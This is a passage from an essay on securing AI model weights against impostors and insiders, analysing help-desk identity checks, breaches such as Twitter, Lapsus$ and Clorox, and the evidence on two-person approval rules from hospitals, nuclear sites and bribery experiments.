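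A ritual can therefore fail because the agent skips it or because the impostor passes it. Suppose agents carry it out on a share *q* of calls, and an impostor then passes with probability *s*. When agents skip it, they help the impostor with probability *a*. The impostor's chance of success on one call is

**(1 − *q*)*a* + *qs***

At a hypothetical help desk, agents perform an identity check on 95% of calls, impostors pass it 1% of the time, and agents who skip it help half of all impostors. An impostor's call then succeeds about 3.5% of the time, and at least one of ten independent calls succeeds about 30% of the time. Making the check impossible to pass would lower the 30% to 22%, while getting agents to perform the existing check on every call would lower it to 10%. If the check were easy to pass, making it impossible to pass would help more, so a company needs to know how often agents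 skip the check and how often impostors pass it before deciding what to fix.

### Why account recovery sets the strength of a login

If a company requires hardware keys but its help desk will replace a lost key for anyone who knows an employee's username, an attacker effectively needs only that username to log in.

A help desk agent who can reset an account's password and second login check, and change the phone number on file, can give an attacker control of all three in one conversation. This undermines the reason for requiring two checks, which is that an attacker should have to defeat each one separately.

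Duane Morris' *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Cybersecurity Threat Alert as Malicious Activity Rises* describes a warning from the state's financial regulator about callers who targeted help desks and call centres. The callers altered their voices and used personal details found online to get passwords reset and to move the second login check to a new device.

### Twitter and Lapsus$

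In July 2020, attackers phoned Twitter employees and claimed to be from the company's IT department, as the passkey callers of 2026 also did. This reversed the usual help-desk deception. Four employees gave up their login details, according to Cooley (2020), in *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial Services' Report*. The attackers took over the accounts of Barack Obama, Elon Musk and others, and used them to steal more than $118,000 in bitcoin.

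Twitter had a second login check. Employees typed their login details into a fake page, and the attackers entered them on the real one. This triggered the second check, which some employees completed, letting the attackers in.

The callers were convincing partly because they said they were calling about the company's VPN, the private connection that staff used to work from home. SC Media's *Twitter hackers lured employees to give up VPN credentials* reports that staff routinely had VPN trouble, and that the attackers seem to have researched employees' job titles and roles. An employee who hung up and called the IT department's listed number would have reached the real IT department, however much the first caller knew.

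The regulator found that Twitter had inadequate access controls and no chief information security officer. It also blamed Twitter for not tightening security when staff began working from home, according to CyberScoop's *New York regulator faults Twitter for lax security measures prior to big account breach*. Cooley concludes that regular training is critical, but the training trials make it hard to accept training as the main remedy. A call-back rule or hardware keys would have addressed this attack more directly.

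If a help desk's identity check is weak, a support agent can follow it exactly and still let in an impostor. Lapsus$ was a loose group of attackers, some of them teenagers, who broke into dozens of large companies and government agencies in 2021 and 2022. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that the US government set up to study major incidents, examined Lapsus$ and several similar groups in its *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). The attackers gathered personal information in advance, including the answers to security questions, and used it to persuade support desks to reset logins.

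Some of the attackers also used SIM swaps, in which a phone company moves a customer's number to a SIM card that the attacker holds. They then used ordinary account-recovery pages, which sent the recovery codes to them. Lapsus$ tried to take over phone accounts linked to the FBI and the US Defense Department this way, but failed because those accounts had extra protections. This is one of the few documented cases in which a stricter check stopped the attackers.

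### MGM Resorts and Clorox

In September 2023 attackers disrupted the hotels and casinos of MGM Resorts, which estimated the cost at about $100 million. According to accounts attributed to the attackers, they found an employee on LinkedIn and talked the help desk into giving them access in about ten minutes. MGM did not confirm that story or say what check its agents had to make, so it is unclear whether the agents skipped the check or the attackers passed it. The story is plausible, because Okta had warned at the end of August that callers were persuading help desks at several US companies to reset the second login checks of highly privileged users.

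The best-documented case comes from a lawsuit, so most of its details are allegations. Clorox, a maker of cleaning products, had hired the services company Cognizant to run its help desk. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* describes the procedure that Clorox says it introduced by January 2023. Agents had to send callers to MyID, a tool that verified employees and let them reset their own passwords. If MyID was unavailable, the agent had to ask for the caller's username and their manager's name, then email both the employee and the manager about the reset.

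Clorox alleges that on 11 August 2023 a help desk agent did none of this. The caller asked for a new password for one employee's account and said they had no VPN password either. The agent reset both, then reset the second login check. In further calls that day, the caller got more resets and had the phone number for texted codes changed. The attacker used this account to learn about the company, then got the help desk to reset the login checks of a second employee, who worked in IT security and had privileged access.

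*Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (Insurance Journal, 2025) reports that Clorox's lawsuit against Cognizant includes three partial transcripts in which support staff allegedly reset passwords without asking for an employee number or a manager's name. Clorox puts its losses at $380 million. Cognizant says Clorox hired it only for a narrow range of help-desk work, which it "reasonably performed", and blames Clorox's own security. *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the case go ahead. The ruling doesn't establish what happened on the calls.

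If Clorox is right, the help desk had a verification procedure and repeatedly skipped it. Following the procedure might not have been enough, because anyone who had studied the company could probably have found the manager's name, and usernames often follow a simple pattern. The emails that were supposed to go to the employee and the manager after each reset, which Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) also describes, may have been the more useful step. An intruder with the employee's login could perhaps have deleted the employee's copy, but the manager would still have received one after the first reset. Clorox says it took three hours to discover the intrusion.

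### Marks and Spencer and the Co-op

In April 2025 attackers broke into the systems of the British retailer Marks and Spencer (M&S). The company's chairman, Archie Norman, told MPs that the attackers had done more than ask for a new password (Business and Trade Sub-Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). "They appeared as an individual, with their details," he said, adding that they got in partly through a third party. He didn't say what check they faced. If they used those details to pass an identity check, the case resembles Lapsus$ more than Clorox.

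M&S discovered the intrusion two days later and estimated the loss at £300 million in profit, before insurance. Norman pointed out that 50,000 people work on the company's systems and that an attacker needs to be lucky with only one of them. That is a sound argument for limiting damage after a break-in, but far fewer people can reset someone else's login, and a company can be much stricter with them.

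The Co-op, another British retailer, suffered a similar attack that spring. Criminals impersonated a colleague and had an account reset, according to Beyond the Vote, a website that summarises parliamentary proceedings. The Co-op noticed within minutes and stopped the attackers from deploying ransomware, but they still copied members' personal data. The two attacks may have differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that a help desk should treat each reset as a possible intrusion and watch the account for the next few hours.

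### A covert test of telephone support

We know about all these cases because the attackers got in, so the cases can't show how often help desks turn impostors away. Lee, Kaiser and colleagues (2020) measured this at five US phone companies in *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps*. They opened 50 prepaid accounts, ten with each company, then called and asked the company to move each number to a new SIM card.

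Three of the companies had weak checks, which callers could pass by giving information that an outsider could find out or influence. The other two had stronger checks, but agents often ignored them. Callers there couldn't answer any of the questions correctly, yet agents still made the change in nine of 20 calls (45%, with a 95% range of 26–66%).

The support staff for prepaid phones were handling real calls and controlled access to someone else's account, so they are closer to the gatekeepers of model weights than the tax officials and university researchers in earlier tests. But they are not corporate help-desk agents, and the companies may have improved since.

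### Seven ways to check a requester

The table compares common checks. It lists asking the caller for a manager's name separately from asking the manager, because a help desk might call either one "manager confirmation".

| Check | What an impostor would need | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Personal questions | The answers, from research, stolen data or guessing | Refusal if they forget an answer |
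| Naming the manager | A staff directory or a social-media profile | Almost none |
| Confirmation by the manager | The manager's account, or a manager who agrees without checking | A wait until the manager replies |
| Call-back to a number on file | Control of the phone number, or an earlier change to the record | Small, unless they have also lost the phone |
| In-person or document check | A good likeness or a forged document, and the nerve to appear | Travel, or a video call |
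| Shared code word | The word, from a leak or a deceived employee | Refusal if they forget it |
| Enforced delay | An employee who doesn't notice or object before the delay ends | Hours or days without access |

Personal questions are the best studied of these checks and perform poorly. Bonneau, Bursztein and colleagues (2015) analysed Google's account-recovery data in *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* and found that an attacker could guess an English-speaking user's favourite food on the first try nearly 20% of the time. About 40% of English-speaking users in the United States could not remember their own answers when they needed them. An agent who enforced such questions strictly would turn away many honest callers, which gives agents a reason to be lenient.

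A question the caller can't prepare for works better than a fixed one. In 2024 a caller imitating the voice of Ferrari's chief executive contacted one of the company's managers. The manager asked which book the chief executive had recommended a few days before, and the caller hung up. But this worked because the manager was suspicious and knew the chief executive well, and a help-desk agent who has never met the caller can't do the same.

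Agreeing on a code word in advance can make that kind of question routine. The FBI has recommended that families use secret words to protect against cloned voices, but advice like this doesn't come with measurements of how well it works. Code words probably suit a small team that has to approve something sensitive at short notice. In a company of thousands, staff would forget them or write them down, and an employee who told the word to one convincing caller would compromise it permanently.

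Having a manager confirm who is asking is a much stronger check than asking for the manager's name, if the manager speaks to the employee before answering. A manager who just replies "yes" to an email adds very little protection, like the tax-agency managers who told staff to go along with a false caller.

An attacker can defeat a call-back by taking over the employee's phone number, as the Lapsus$ attackers could through SIM swaps and call forwarding, or by getting the number on file changed first. The Clorox agent allegedly changed the number for texted codes on request, and a call-back to a number changed that way would have reached the attacker. The help desk should therefore call a number that its own agents can't edit, and any recent change to that number should block a reset.

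Finance departments have long used call-backs before paying into a new account. But companies seldom count the frauds this prevents, and no one can calculate a failure rate from single cases such as Arup's.

In-person and document checks make an impostor take a personal risk. The Massachusetts Comptroller's *Password Resets are Targets for Fraudsters* tells state departments not to reset passwords based only on a ticket, email or call. It recommends confirming the person's identity by video, with their employee ID if necessary. One organisation in the Cyber Safety Review Board's study also began using video to verify people before resetting a second login check. Neither source reports what effect the video checks had.

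People are worse than they expect at matching a stranger to a photograph. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, asked Australian passport officers to compare live people with photos on ID cards. The officers accepted 14% of the photos that showed someone else, and longer experience did not make them more accurate. On a video call, the face may also be synthetic. An AI company would do better to have a requester's colleagues, or a guard with access to staff records, confirm the requester's identity in person. M&S went further during its recovery and required everyone working on its systems to do so from inside a protected data centre.

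An enforced delay gives the real employee time to object, but only if the company also sends a notice that the attacker can't intercept, such as a message to the employee's manager and to every device already on the account. A before-and-after comparison from payment fraud is encouraging. *Large-scale SIM swap fraud* (Assolini and Tenreiro, 2019) describes how banks in Mozambique began blocking payments from customers whose SIM cards had changed in the past two or three days. The country's largest bank had been seeing about 17 SIM-swap frauds a month, and such cases almost disappeared at the banks that adopted the check.

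There was no control group, and some criminals may have moved to other kinds of fraud. But the fall was large, and the measure did not depend on bank employees noticing anything. The delay also rarely inconvenienced honest customers, because people seldom change their SIM card and need to make an urgent payment on the same day. Being locked out of a training run for two days would disrupt an engineer's work more, so a company might give the engineer immediate access to email and ordinary tools while delaying access to weights.

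### Whether staff perform compulsory steps

The Clorox allegations and the calls to phone companies suggest that agents often skip steps their employers require. Surgery provides much more evidence on this problem, because hospitals around the world have adopted the World Health Organization's surgical checklist. Staff read some of its 19 items aloud before anaesthesia, some before the first cut and the rest before the patient leaves the operating room. One of the first items is to confirm who the patient is.

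*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of a surgical checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. The study compared 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 after. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with serious complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

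Ontario then required its hospitals to use a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) covered more than 200,000 operations at 101 of those hospitals, in the three months before and the three months after each hospital began using a checklist. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Chance could explain both differences.

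The Ontario study could have missed a worthwhile benefit from the checklist, since its 95% range for the change in the odds of death runs from a fall of about 20% to a rise of about 3%. That range does rule out anything like the near-halving in the 2009 study. The 2009 study had no control group, and its hospitals had volunteered and received help from the research team, so part of their improvement may have come from the extra attention. There was also less risk to reduce in Ontario, where fewer than one in 100 patients died even before the checklist was introduced.

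Another explanation is that many Ontario teams filled in the form without performing the steps. Hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all operations, but they were counting completed forms. For *Implementing a surgical checklist*, Levy, Senter and colleagues (2012) sent observers to 142 operations at a children's hospital. The hospital's records showed that teams had completed the part of the checklist due before the first cut every time, but the observers found that teams performed an average of four of its 13 steps, and no team performed all of them.

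That study took place in Texas, so it can't establish what happened in Ontario. It does show that records of compliance can differ greatly from what people actually do, and a help desk could have the same problem. Clorox says its service-desk manager met the Cognizant team's managers every week to discuss rules and updates. A company may learn from such meetings whether the contractor knows the rules, but not what agents do on the telephone.

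Help desks have one advantage over operating rooms, which is that many already record their calls. If agents skip the ritual on 20% of calls, a random sample of 20 recordings has a 99% chance of including at least one such call. If they skip it on 5%, the chance is still 64%. A company also needs to know how often agents who skip the ritual go on to grant the request, which it could measure with test calls by impostors.

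### Urgent requests and senior staff

A common objection to strict checks is that staff will skip them when the request is urgent or the requester is important. Hofling's nurses obeyed a doctor whose anger they feared, and RAND's experts worried that an attacker might cause an emergency to get a safeguard set aside. Companies also have legitimate reasons for exceptions. If a cluster is failing at 3 a.m. and the only engineer who can repair it is locked out, a slow check could do more harm than most impostors would.

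The Lapsus$ attackers exploited an exception of this kind. US law lets phone and internet companies give customer records to the authorities immediately when someone's life is in danger. Members of the group sent false emergency requests, and the Cyber Safety Review Board found that companies often had no way to authenticate such requests. Criminals used compromised government email accounts and official logos. Security researchers told the board that they were tracking at least 112 domains from which attackers had sent these requests, including some that belonged to law-enforcement agencies.

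Refusing all emergency requests would put lives at risk, but an employee can verify one by ringing the police force on its published number, which usually takes minutes. Because an impostor can claim urgency as easily as anyone else, urgent requests still need checking. The check should be fast, and someone should be available to perform it at any hour.

The case for exempting senior staff is even weaker, because their accounts usually give access to more and an impostor would gain the most from getting past the check. A company can spare executives most of the inconvenience by giving them spare keys and an assistant who can confirm requests in person. It also has to protect the agent who makes an executive wait. Public thanks from that executive would probably protect the agent more than a line in the policy, though nobody in these studies tested this.

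Software can take much of this pressure off the agent. If the system will not issue a new login until the identity checks are complete, shouting at the agent won't get the caller one, and the agent can truthfully say so. Hospitals have tried this approach with drugs. Nurses scan barcodes on the patient's wristband and the medicine, and the computer warns them if the two don't match the doctor's order. Poon, Keohane and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of Bar-Code Technology on the Safety of Medication Administration*, watched more than 14,000 doses being given at a Boston hospital. Errors other than wrong timing occurred in 11.5% of doses on units without the system and 6.8% on units with it.

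That is a substantial improvement, but some errors remained, and nurses can get around the system. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) describes 15 kinds of workaround, including scanning a copy of a patient's barcode that staff kept somewhere more convenient. Nurses overrode the computer's warnings for about 10% of medications. Many had a practical reason, such as a damaged label or a scanner that did not work.

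A help desk that makes agents tick a box marked "identity confirmed" would invite the same behaviour, because agents could tick the box without checking. The system needs evidence that the agent can't supply. For example, it could place the call-back itself or wait for the manager to approve the reset from the manager's own account. It also has to work reliably, or agents will find a workaround to help honest callers, and impostors can use it too.

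Some people must still be able to override the software when it fails. A company can keep that group small, alert the security team whenever someone uses the override, and require a second person to approve it. Routine identity checks can cost far less than a successful attack. At a help desk that handles 1,000 resets a month, an extra ten minutes on each adds 2,000 hours of work a year, roughly the hours of one full-time employee. Clorox says it spent $49 million repairing the damage from the attack it suffered, not including lost sales.

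## Requiring a second person's approval

Multi-party authorization requires two or more people to approve an action before it proceeds. A company can require it for overriding help-desk procedures, reading a weights file, using a decryption key, changing a training run's code or adding a login method to someone's account. Anthropic, for example, uses two-party control to protect its model weights.

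When two people must approve a request, an impostor who fools only one of them gets nothing. But the second gatekeeper often works beside the first, reads the same message and has the same reasons to believe it. Hospitals and economists have found that a second person often adds much less than one would hope.

### Four ways to share control

Two-party control requires two people to consent to an action. One of them is usually the requester, so the decision rests with one other person. An attacker who has taken over the requester's account needs only that person's approval.

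With *k*-of-*n* approval, any *k* people from a list of *n* can authorize the action. For example, a company might let any three of five executives release a master key. The two extra executives allow the company to release the key when someone is ill, but they also give an attacker more people to try.

Separation of duties splits a task so that no one person has every permission the task requires. One administrator might control the storage that holds the encrypted weights, while another controls the decryption key. The US Department of Defense applies this principle to nuclear weapons. "Sigma 14" access covers information about how someone might defeat a weapon's protections against unauthorized use, and the department bars people with that access from two-person teams that can reach a weapon.

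In code review, a second engineer reads a proposed change to a program. This is a form of two-party control if the company's systems block unreviewed code from running. If an engineer can run the change before anyone reviews it, the review only leaves a record, as an access log does.

| Arrangement | Effect on a deceived employee | Effect on a dishonest employee acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Two-party control | Stops the mistake if the second person notices it | Forces them to fool or recruit a colleague |
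| *k*-of-*n* approval | The same, but an attacker can choose whom to ask | The same, with more colleagues needed if *k* is larger |
| Separation of duties | Limits the damage to that employee's part of the task | Prevents them from completing the task |
| Code review before the code runs | Stops a harmful change if the reviewer understands it | Forces them to disguise the change |
| Review or log afterwards | Only leaves a record | Only leaves a record, but may deter them |

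A record may deter a dishonest employee who fears discovery, but it can't deter an employee who has been tricked into thinking the request is genuine.

The approver also needs a different check for each kind of false request. Calling the account's owner will expose an attacker who is using a stolen account. But an owner who is dishonest or has been deceived will confirm the request, so the approver then needs evidence that the work requires the access, such as an approved experiment that uses those weights.

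### When both people make the same mistake

Suppose an action needs two approvers besides the requester, and each would approve 20% of false requests. If their errors are independent, both approve 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of false requests. But approvers who share an office, a deadline and a source of information will tend to go wrong together. The correlation *r* measures this tendency. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. For two approvers with the same failure rate *p*, the chance that both fail is

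***p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)**

The first term is the chance that both approvers fail if their errors are independent, and the second is the extra chance from their tendency to fail together. With *p* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.5, the two terms are 4% and 8%, so both approvers fail 12% of the time. If the first approver makes the mistake, the second has a 60% chance of making it too, instead of 20%.

| Failure rate of each approver | Both fail, *r* = 0 | Both fail, *r* = 0.5 | Both fail, *r* = 1 |
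|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 12% | 20% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 2.6% | 5% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 1% |

Correlation between approvers' failures matters most when each approver rarely fails. Two approvers who each fail 1% of the time are a hundred times safer than one if their failures are independent, but only about twice as safe if their failures have a correlation of 0.5. A company that has already selected and trained careful approvers may therefore gain more from making their checks different than from making each approver slightly more careful.

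The tax-agency employees and the managers who told them to comply with an impostor on the phone probably made highly correlated errors. An AI company could reduce this correlation by giving its two approvers different jobs. One could check the request against the project's records, and the other could call the requester on a number already on file. The approval system could also hide the first decision until the second person has made theirs, because seeing a colleague's approval gives them a reason to stop checking.

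### Asking one colleague after another

Many approval systems let any of several colleagues approve a request. If an attacker with a stolen account can try five colleagues in turn, and each independently approves 20% of false requests, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. Assigning a single approver would lower that chance to 20% while still requiring two people.

*Multi-party approval with JIT Access 1.2* (2023) describes a tool that can require a second person's approval for temporary permissions. An employee types a reason and picks an approver from a list of qualified colleagues. The approver gets an email, sees the reason, and either approves the request or disregards it. One approval is enough. This is convenient for honest staff, who can ask whoever is free, but an attacker can pick the most lenient colleague. If an approver disregards a suspicious request, the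 next person asked gets no warning.

Correlation between approvers' decisions hinders an attacker who can ask another colleague after a refusal. If all five colleagues always made the same decision, asking the other four would gain the attacker nothing, and the chance of approval would stay at 20%. Varied approvers therefore improve security when all of them must agree but weaken it when the requester needs only one.

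One remedy is for the system to assign the approver. But an honest engineer would probably choose the colleague who best understands the project, and the system may not. A company can reduce this problem by having the system choose at random among people who know the work.

Another remedy is to have the first refusal close the request and alert the security team. The attacker's chance then falls back to 20%, however many approvers are on the list. Leaving approvers to decide whether to report a refused request helps much less. At the tax agency in 2007, at most eight of the 41 employees who refused the false caller reported the call. If approvers reported refused requests that rarely, an attacker with five colleagues to try would still succeed about half of the time.

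Requiring more approvals makes an attack harder, but by less than it seems if the attacker can choose whom to ask. Under the same assumptions, an attacker who needs approval from any two people on a list of five succeeds 26% of the time, compared with 4% when the two approvers are assigned. Adding people to the list raises the attacker's chance of success because it provides more people to target.

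### Second checks in hospitals

Hospitals have required second checks on some drugs for decades. Before a nurse gives the drug, a colleague confirms details such as the dose and the patient's identity. The check is independent if the colleague works out the answer alone, and "primed" if the first nurse tells the colleague what to expect.

In a systematic review, Koyama and colleagues (2019) found 13 studies of double-checking medication and rated only three as good. Two of those three compared error rates with and without a second check. In a Finnish hospital, the odds of an error were 56% lower for double-checked doses, but the study did not randomize which doses were checked. The other study tested 43 pairs of nurses in a simulation with planted errors. A third of the pairs told to double-check noticed the wrong dose, compared with 9% of those told to single-check. All of the pairs told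 to double-check noticed a wrong drug, compared with 54% of the others.

The simulation suggests a benefit, but the difference for the wrong dose could be due to chance. The two groups also handled different drugs, and nurses may take more care with insulin, which the double-check group handled. Even in that group, two-thirds of the pairs missed the wrong dose. The study's observers saw junior nurses leave a senior colleague's error uncorrected.

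The largest trial in the review, published in 1992, covered 129,234 doses on three wards for elderly patients. Recorded errors fell from 2.98 per 1,000 doses with one nurse to 2.12 with two, so a second nurse had to check about 1,160 doses to avoid one recorded error. If both nurses were equally likely to make a mistake, this 29% fall corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7 in the formula above. The correlation is a rough estimate because the researchers relied partly on voluntary incident reports and probably missed many errors.

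Observations at a children's hospital in Sydney help explain such high correlations. In 2016, trained observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of those doses and described in detail how to do one.

| What nurses did when policy required an independent check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
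| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Hospital staff almost always did a second check when one was required, but almost none of these checks were independent, as the policy required. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a check and 71 without, counting any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error. Checking may still have a moderate benefit, since the 95% range for its effect runs from 35% lower odds of an error to 21% higher. The observers saw too few independent checks to tell whether those work.

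The results were better when nurses could choose whether to ask for a check. They double-checked 416 of the 1,577 doses for which policy did not require it, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses than for the rest. Nurses who choose to ask for a check may be more careful anyway. But nurses with less than two years' experience asked more often, which suggests that some of them asked because they were unsure. A second person may be more useful when the first has a real question than when the first only needs a signature.

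The required checks also took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes each, which added up to about 133 hours of nursing time a day across the hospital.

In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a more recent simulation with opioids, participants performed a median of one of the seven steps in a double check. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of why nurses skip these checks, lists frequent interruptions, high workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary. Approvers at an AI company could easily skip checks for the same reasons.

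The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US body that promotes double checking, responded that the 2019 review should not dissuade hospitals from using independent checks judiciously. That is reasonable about independent checks, because hardly anyone has tested them, but it is a poor defence of the checks nurses actually perform.

Two approvers' errors are probably more correlated than those of two nurses checking a dose, because an attacker can design a request to satisfy both approvers, while nobody designs a wrong dose to look right. But an approver can usually spend an hour on a request for weights, which a nurse with a patient waiting can't do.

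### Two officials and one bribe

The hospital studies concern honest mistakes. A second person might also prevent dishonesty, which is why many organisations recommend what economists call the four-eyes principle. Schickora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested it on 192 people in Munich.

In the basic game, one participant played a briber and another an official. The briber could offer up to 12 units of money, which the experimenters tripled. The official could reject the bribe, accept it and return the favour, or accept it and do nothing. Returning the favour gave the briber 16 units, cost the official 4 and took 24 from other participants or a charity. In some versions, two officials decided together. If they still disagreed after two tries, they could exchange messages for a minute. If that failed, the honest choice took effect, so either official could block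 the deal.

Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with one official. With two, they succeeded 47% of the time when each received the full bribe and 42% when they split it. If two officials had decided independently, each with a 25% chance of cooperating, about 6% of deals would have succeeded.

Schickora concluded from the officials' choices and messages that pairs were better at working out how to profit over the game's ten rounds, and that discussing profit displaced their concern for the victims. Pairs were more corrupt than individuals mainly when the bribe was large, which fits this explanation.

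The result is a serious warning about pairs who can discuss an offer, but the danger is probably smaller at a company. Participants earned about €14 on average, stayed anonymous and could not report each other. Both officials received the offer automatically, whereas a dishonest employee has to choose a colleague to approach and may lose their job if that colleague reports them. A later experiment put the second person on the briber's side. This made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated, so the effect of a second person seems to depend on the game's design.

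The rule can make leaks by dishonest staff less likely. In Sella Nevo's example of 50 employees, any of whom could leak the weights alone, the chance of a leak was nearly two-thirds. If a leak needs two willing people, the chance that the 50 include at least two is about 26%, assuming each employee's willingness is independent of the others'. Those two would also have to find each other, which is harder if the system assigns approvers. Rotating the pairs should also help, since Schickora's officials kept the same partner for all ten rounds.

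According to Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, groups of conspiring insiders committed about 10% of the crimes in one database. The share might be higher if more organisations required two people's approval, because criminals would then have more reason to recruit a second insider. The next section covers how criminals recruit insiders.

Attackers can also coerce both people. In 2004, thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where the vault opened only if two managers worked together. The thieves dressed as police officers, went to two managers' homes, took their families hostage and forced both managers to help. Bunn and Sagan point out that no background check could have prevented this. Keeping the approvers' names from outsiders would make such a plan harder.

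### The nuclear two-person rule

The best-known form of two-party control protects nuclear weapons. The US Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) aims to prevent a person acting alone from performing an incorrect or unauthorized act on a weapon. Russia's nuclear guard forces use a three-man rule, according to Bunn's *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004).

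Two details of the American rule would be useful elsewhere. First, both people must know the safety requirements of the task and be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". By that standard, a manager who can't read training code couldn't be the second person approving a change to a training run. Second, the US Air Force treats it as a violation if someone alone in a restricted zone has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if they do nothing. A company that looked only for misuse of its weights would miss most of the occasions when one person could have misused them.

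Even strict rules depend on people following them. In August 2007, a bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Louisiana carrying missiles with six nuclear warheads that nobody had noticed. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, four groups were supposed to check what the missiles contained before the flight, but they did not follow the procedures. Minot had once marked nuclear missiles with orange cones and several placards, but by 2007 it used a single sheet of paper instead. The US Air Force's investigators found that staff had "either ignored or disregarded" a system of checks and balances.

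If each of the four groups had independently missed the warheads 10% of the time, all four would have missed them on one flight in 10,000. The failures probably weren't independent, because standards had slipped across the base and weakened every check.

### Can more people make a system less safe?

The political scientist Scott Sagan made a general argument from such failures. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he warned that adding guards to nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11 could make the sites less secure. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, sets out Sagan's three mechanisms:

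1. **Common-mode error.** An added part can cause the whole system to fail. A second aircraft engine is a useful backup, but it is also another engine that can catch fire. Likewise, each new guard might be working for the attackers.
2. **Social shirking.** People do less when they expect someone else to do the job.
3. **Overcompensation.** People who feel safer take more risks.

Shirking is the most obvious danger when two people must approve a request. Each may sign quickly, believing that the other has checked it or will.

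Bunn replied that Sagan had given a warning, not a proof, because nobody knows how strong these effects are. Sagan's example of shirking starts with one guard who is 75% effective and assumes that each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn changed this assumption slightly, so that each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level, and got a very different result. The table applies both assumptions to a system that works if at least one person does their job, as when any approver can block a request.

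| People | No shirking | Each loses 15 points per added colleague | Each loses 15% per added colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 94% | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 98% | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | Nearly 100% | 76% | 92% |
| 6 | Nearly 100% | 0% | 91% |

Even under Sagan's harsher assumption, adding a second person clearly helps. A third adds nothing under that assumption and only three percentage points under Bunn's. These percentages are illustrative, but they support requiring approval from two people who take the job seriously over collecting five signatures.

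Bunn also noted that a larger staff can make a two-person rule possible, because a very small team may not have two qualified people on duty. Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's mechanisms in a computer simulation. Common-mode error made security worse as the number of guards grew, and shirking aggravated the problem. Overcompensation alone did not make security worse as guards were added, but it left the system more vulnerable to that effect. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is consistent, but not how large the effects are at a real site, because Ghaffarzadegan had to choose the strength of each one.

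### Rare attacks and tired approvers

An approver who handles 40 requests a day sees about 10,000 a year, and in most years none will be an attack. Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets, such as weapons in X-ray images of luggage, when the targets are rare. This low-prevalence effect arises because people who expect to find nothing stop looking sooner and want stronger evidence before they conclude something is wrong. Years of genuine requests may therefore make an approver worse at noticing a false one. Two approvers on the same team see equally few attacks, so the effect weakens both.

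The effect also means that a test can overstate how well approvers detect false requests. If half of the requests in an exercise are false, participants look for them in a way that nobody does during normal work.

Approval fatigue is a separate problem, caused by making too many decisions. An approver who questions 2% of those 10,000 genuine requests annoys 200 colleagues a year without catching an attacker, so most people will learn to ask fewer questions.

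Frequent false alarms can lead guards to ignore real ones. In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12, a site in Tennessee that stores enough weapons-grade uranium for thousands of bombs. They set off several alarms, but Bunn and Sagan report that nobody investigated until they had spent some time hammering on the wall of the building. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras that guards needed to check them had been broken for months. At other sites, guards tired of false alarms switched the detectors off.

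The most direct remedy for fatigue is to send approvers fewer requests. Software can grant routine, low-risk permissions automatically, so that people decide only the cases that need thought. To make false requests less rare, a company can plant harmless ones among the real ones. Planting twenty a year among 10,000 requests would make about one request in 500 false. That may still be too rare to keep people alert, and the phishing trials give little reason to expect approvers to learn much from their mistakes. But the company could then measure its own approvers' failure rate, which would be a better guide than a rate measured in nurses.

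### What a second approval costs an attacker

A fallible second approver can still be worth having, because an attacker has to take a risk to get past them. *Design for Least Privilege*, by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, makes this case for multi-party authorization in describing Google's practice. An outside attacker must either compromise a second person or prepare a request good enough to pass review, and risks detection either way. An employee who tries the same thing risks disciplinary action.

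Suppose an approver wrongly accepts 20% of false requests, ignores 50% and reports 30%. Even with this poor record, an attacker using a stolen account would be more likely to be exposed than to succeed. Without the second-approval rule, the attacker could use the account's permissions immediately, and nobody would have a reason to investigate.

How much the risk of being reported deters someone depends on what they have to lose. A state-backed team that has spent months getting into a network may lose all its work after one report, while a criminal who bought a password last week can buy another. Dishonest employees probably have the most to lose, because the request is in their own name. The defence therefore works best against insiders and patient professionals, but it relies on approvers reporting the requests they refuse.

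### Enforcing approval in software

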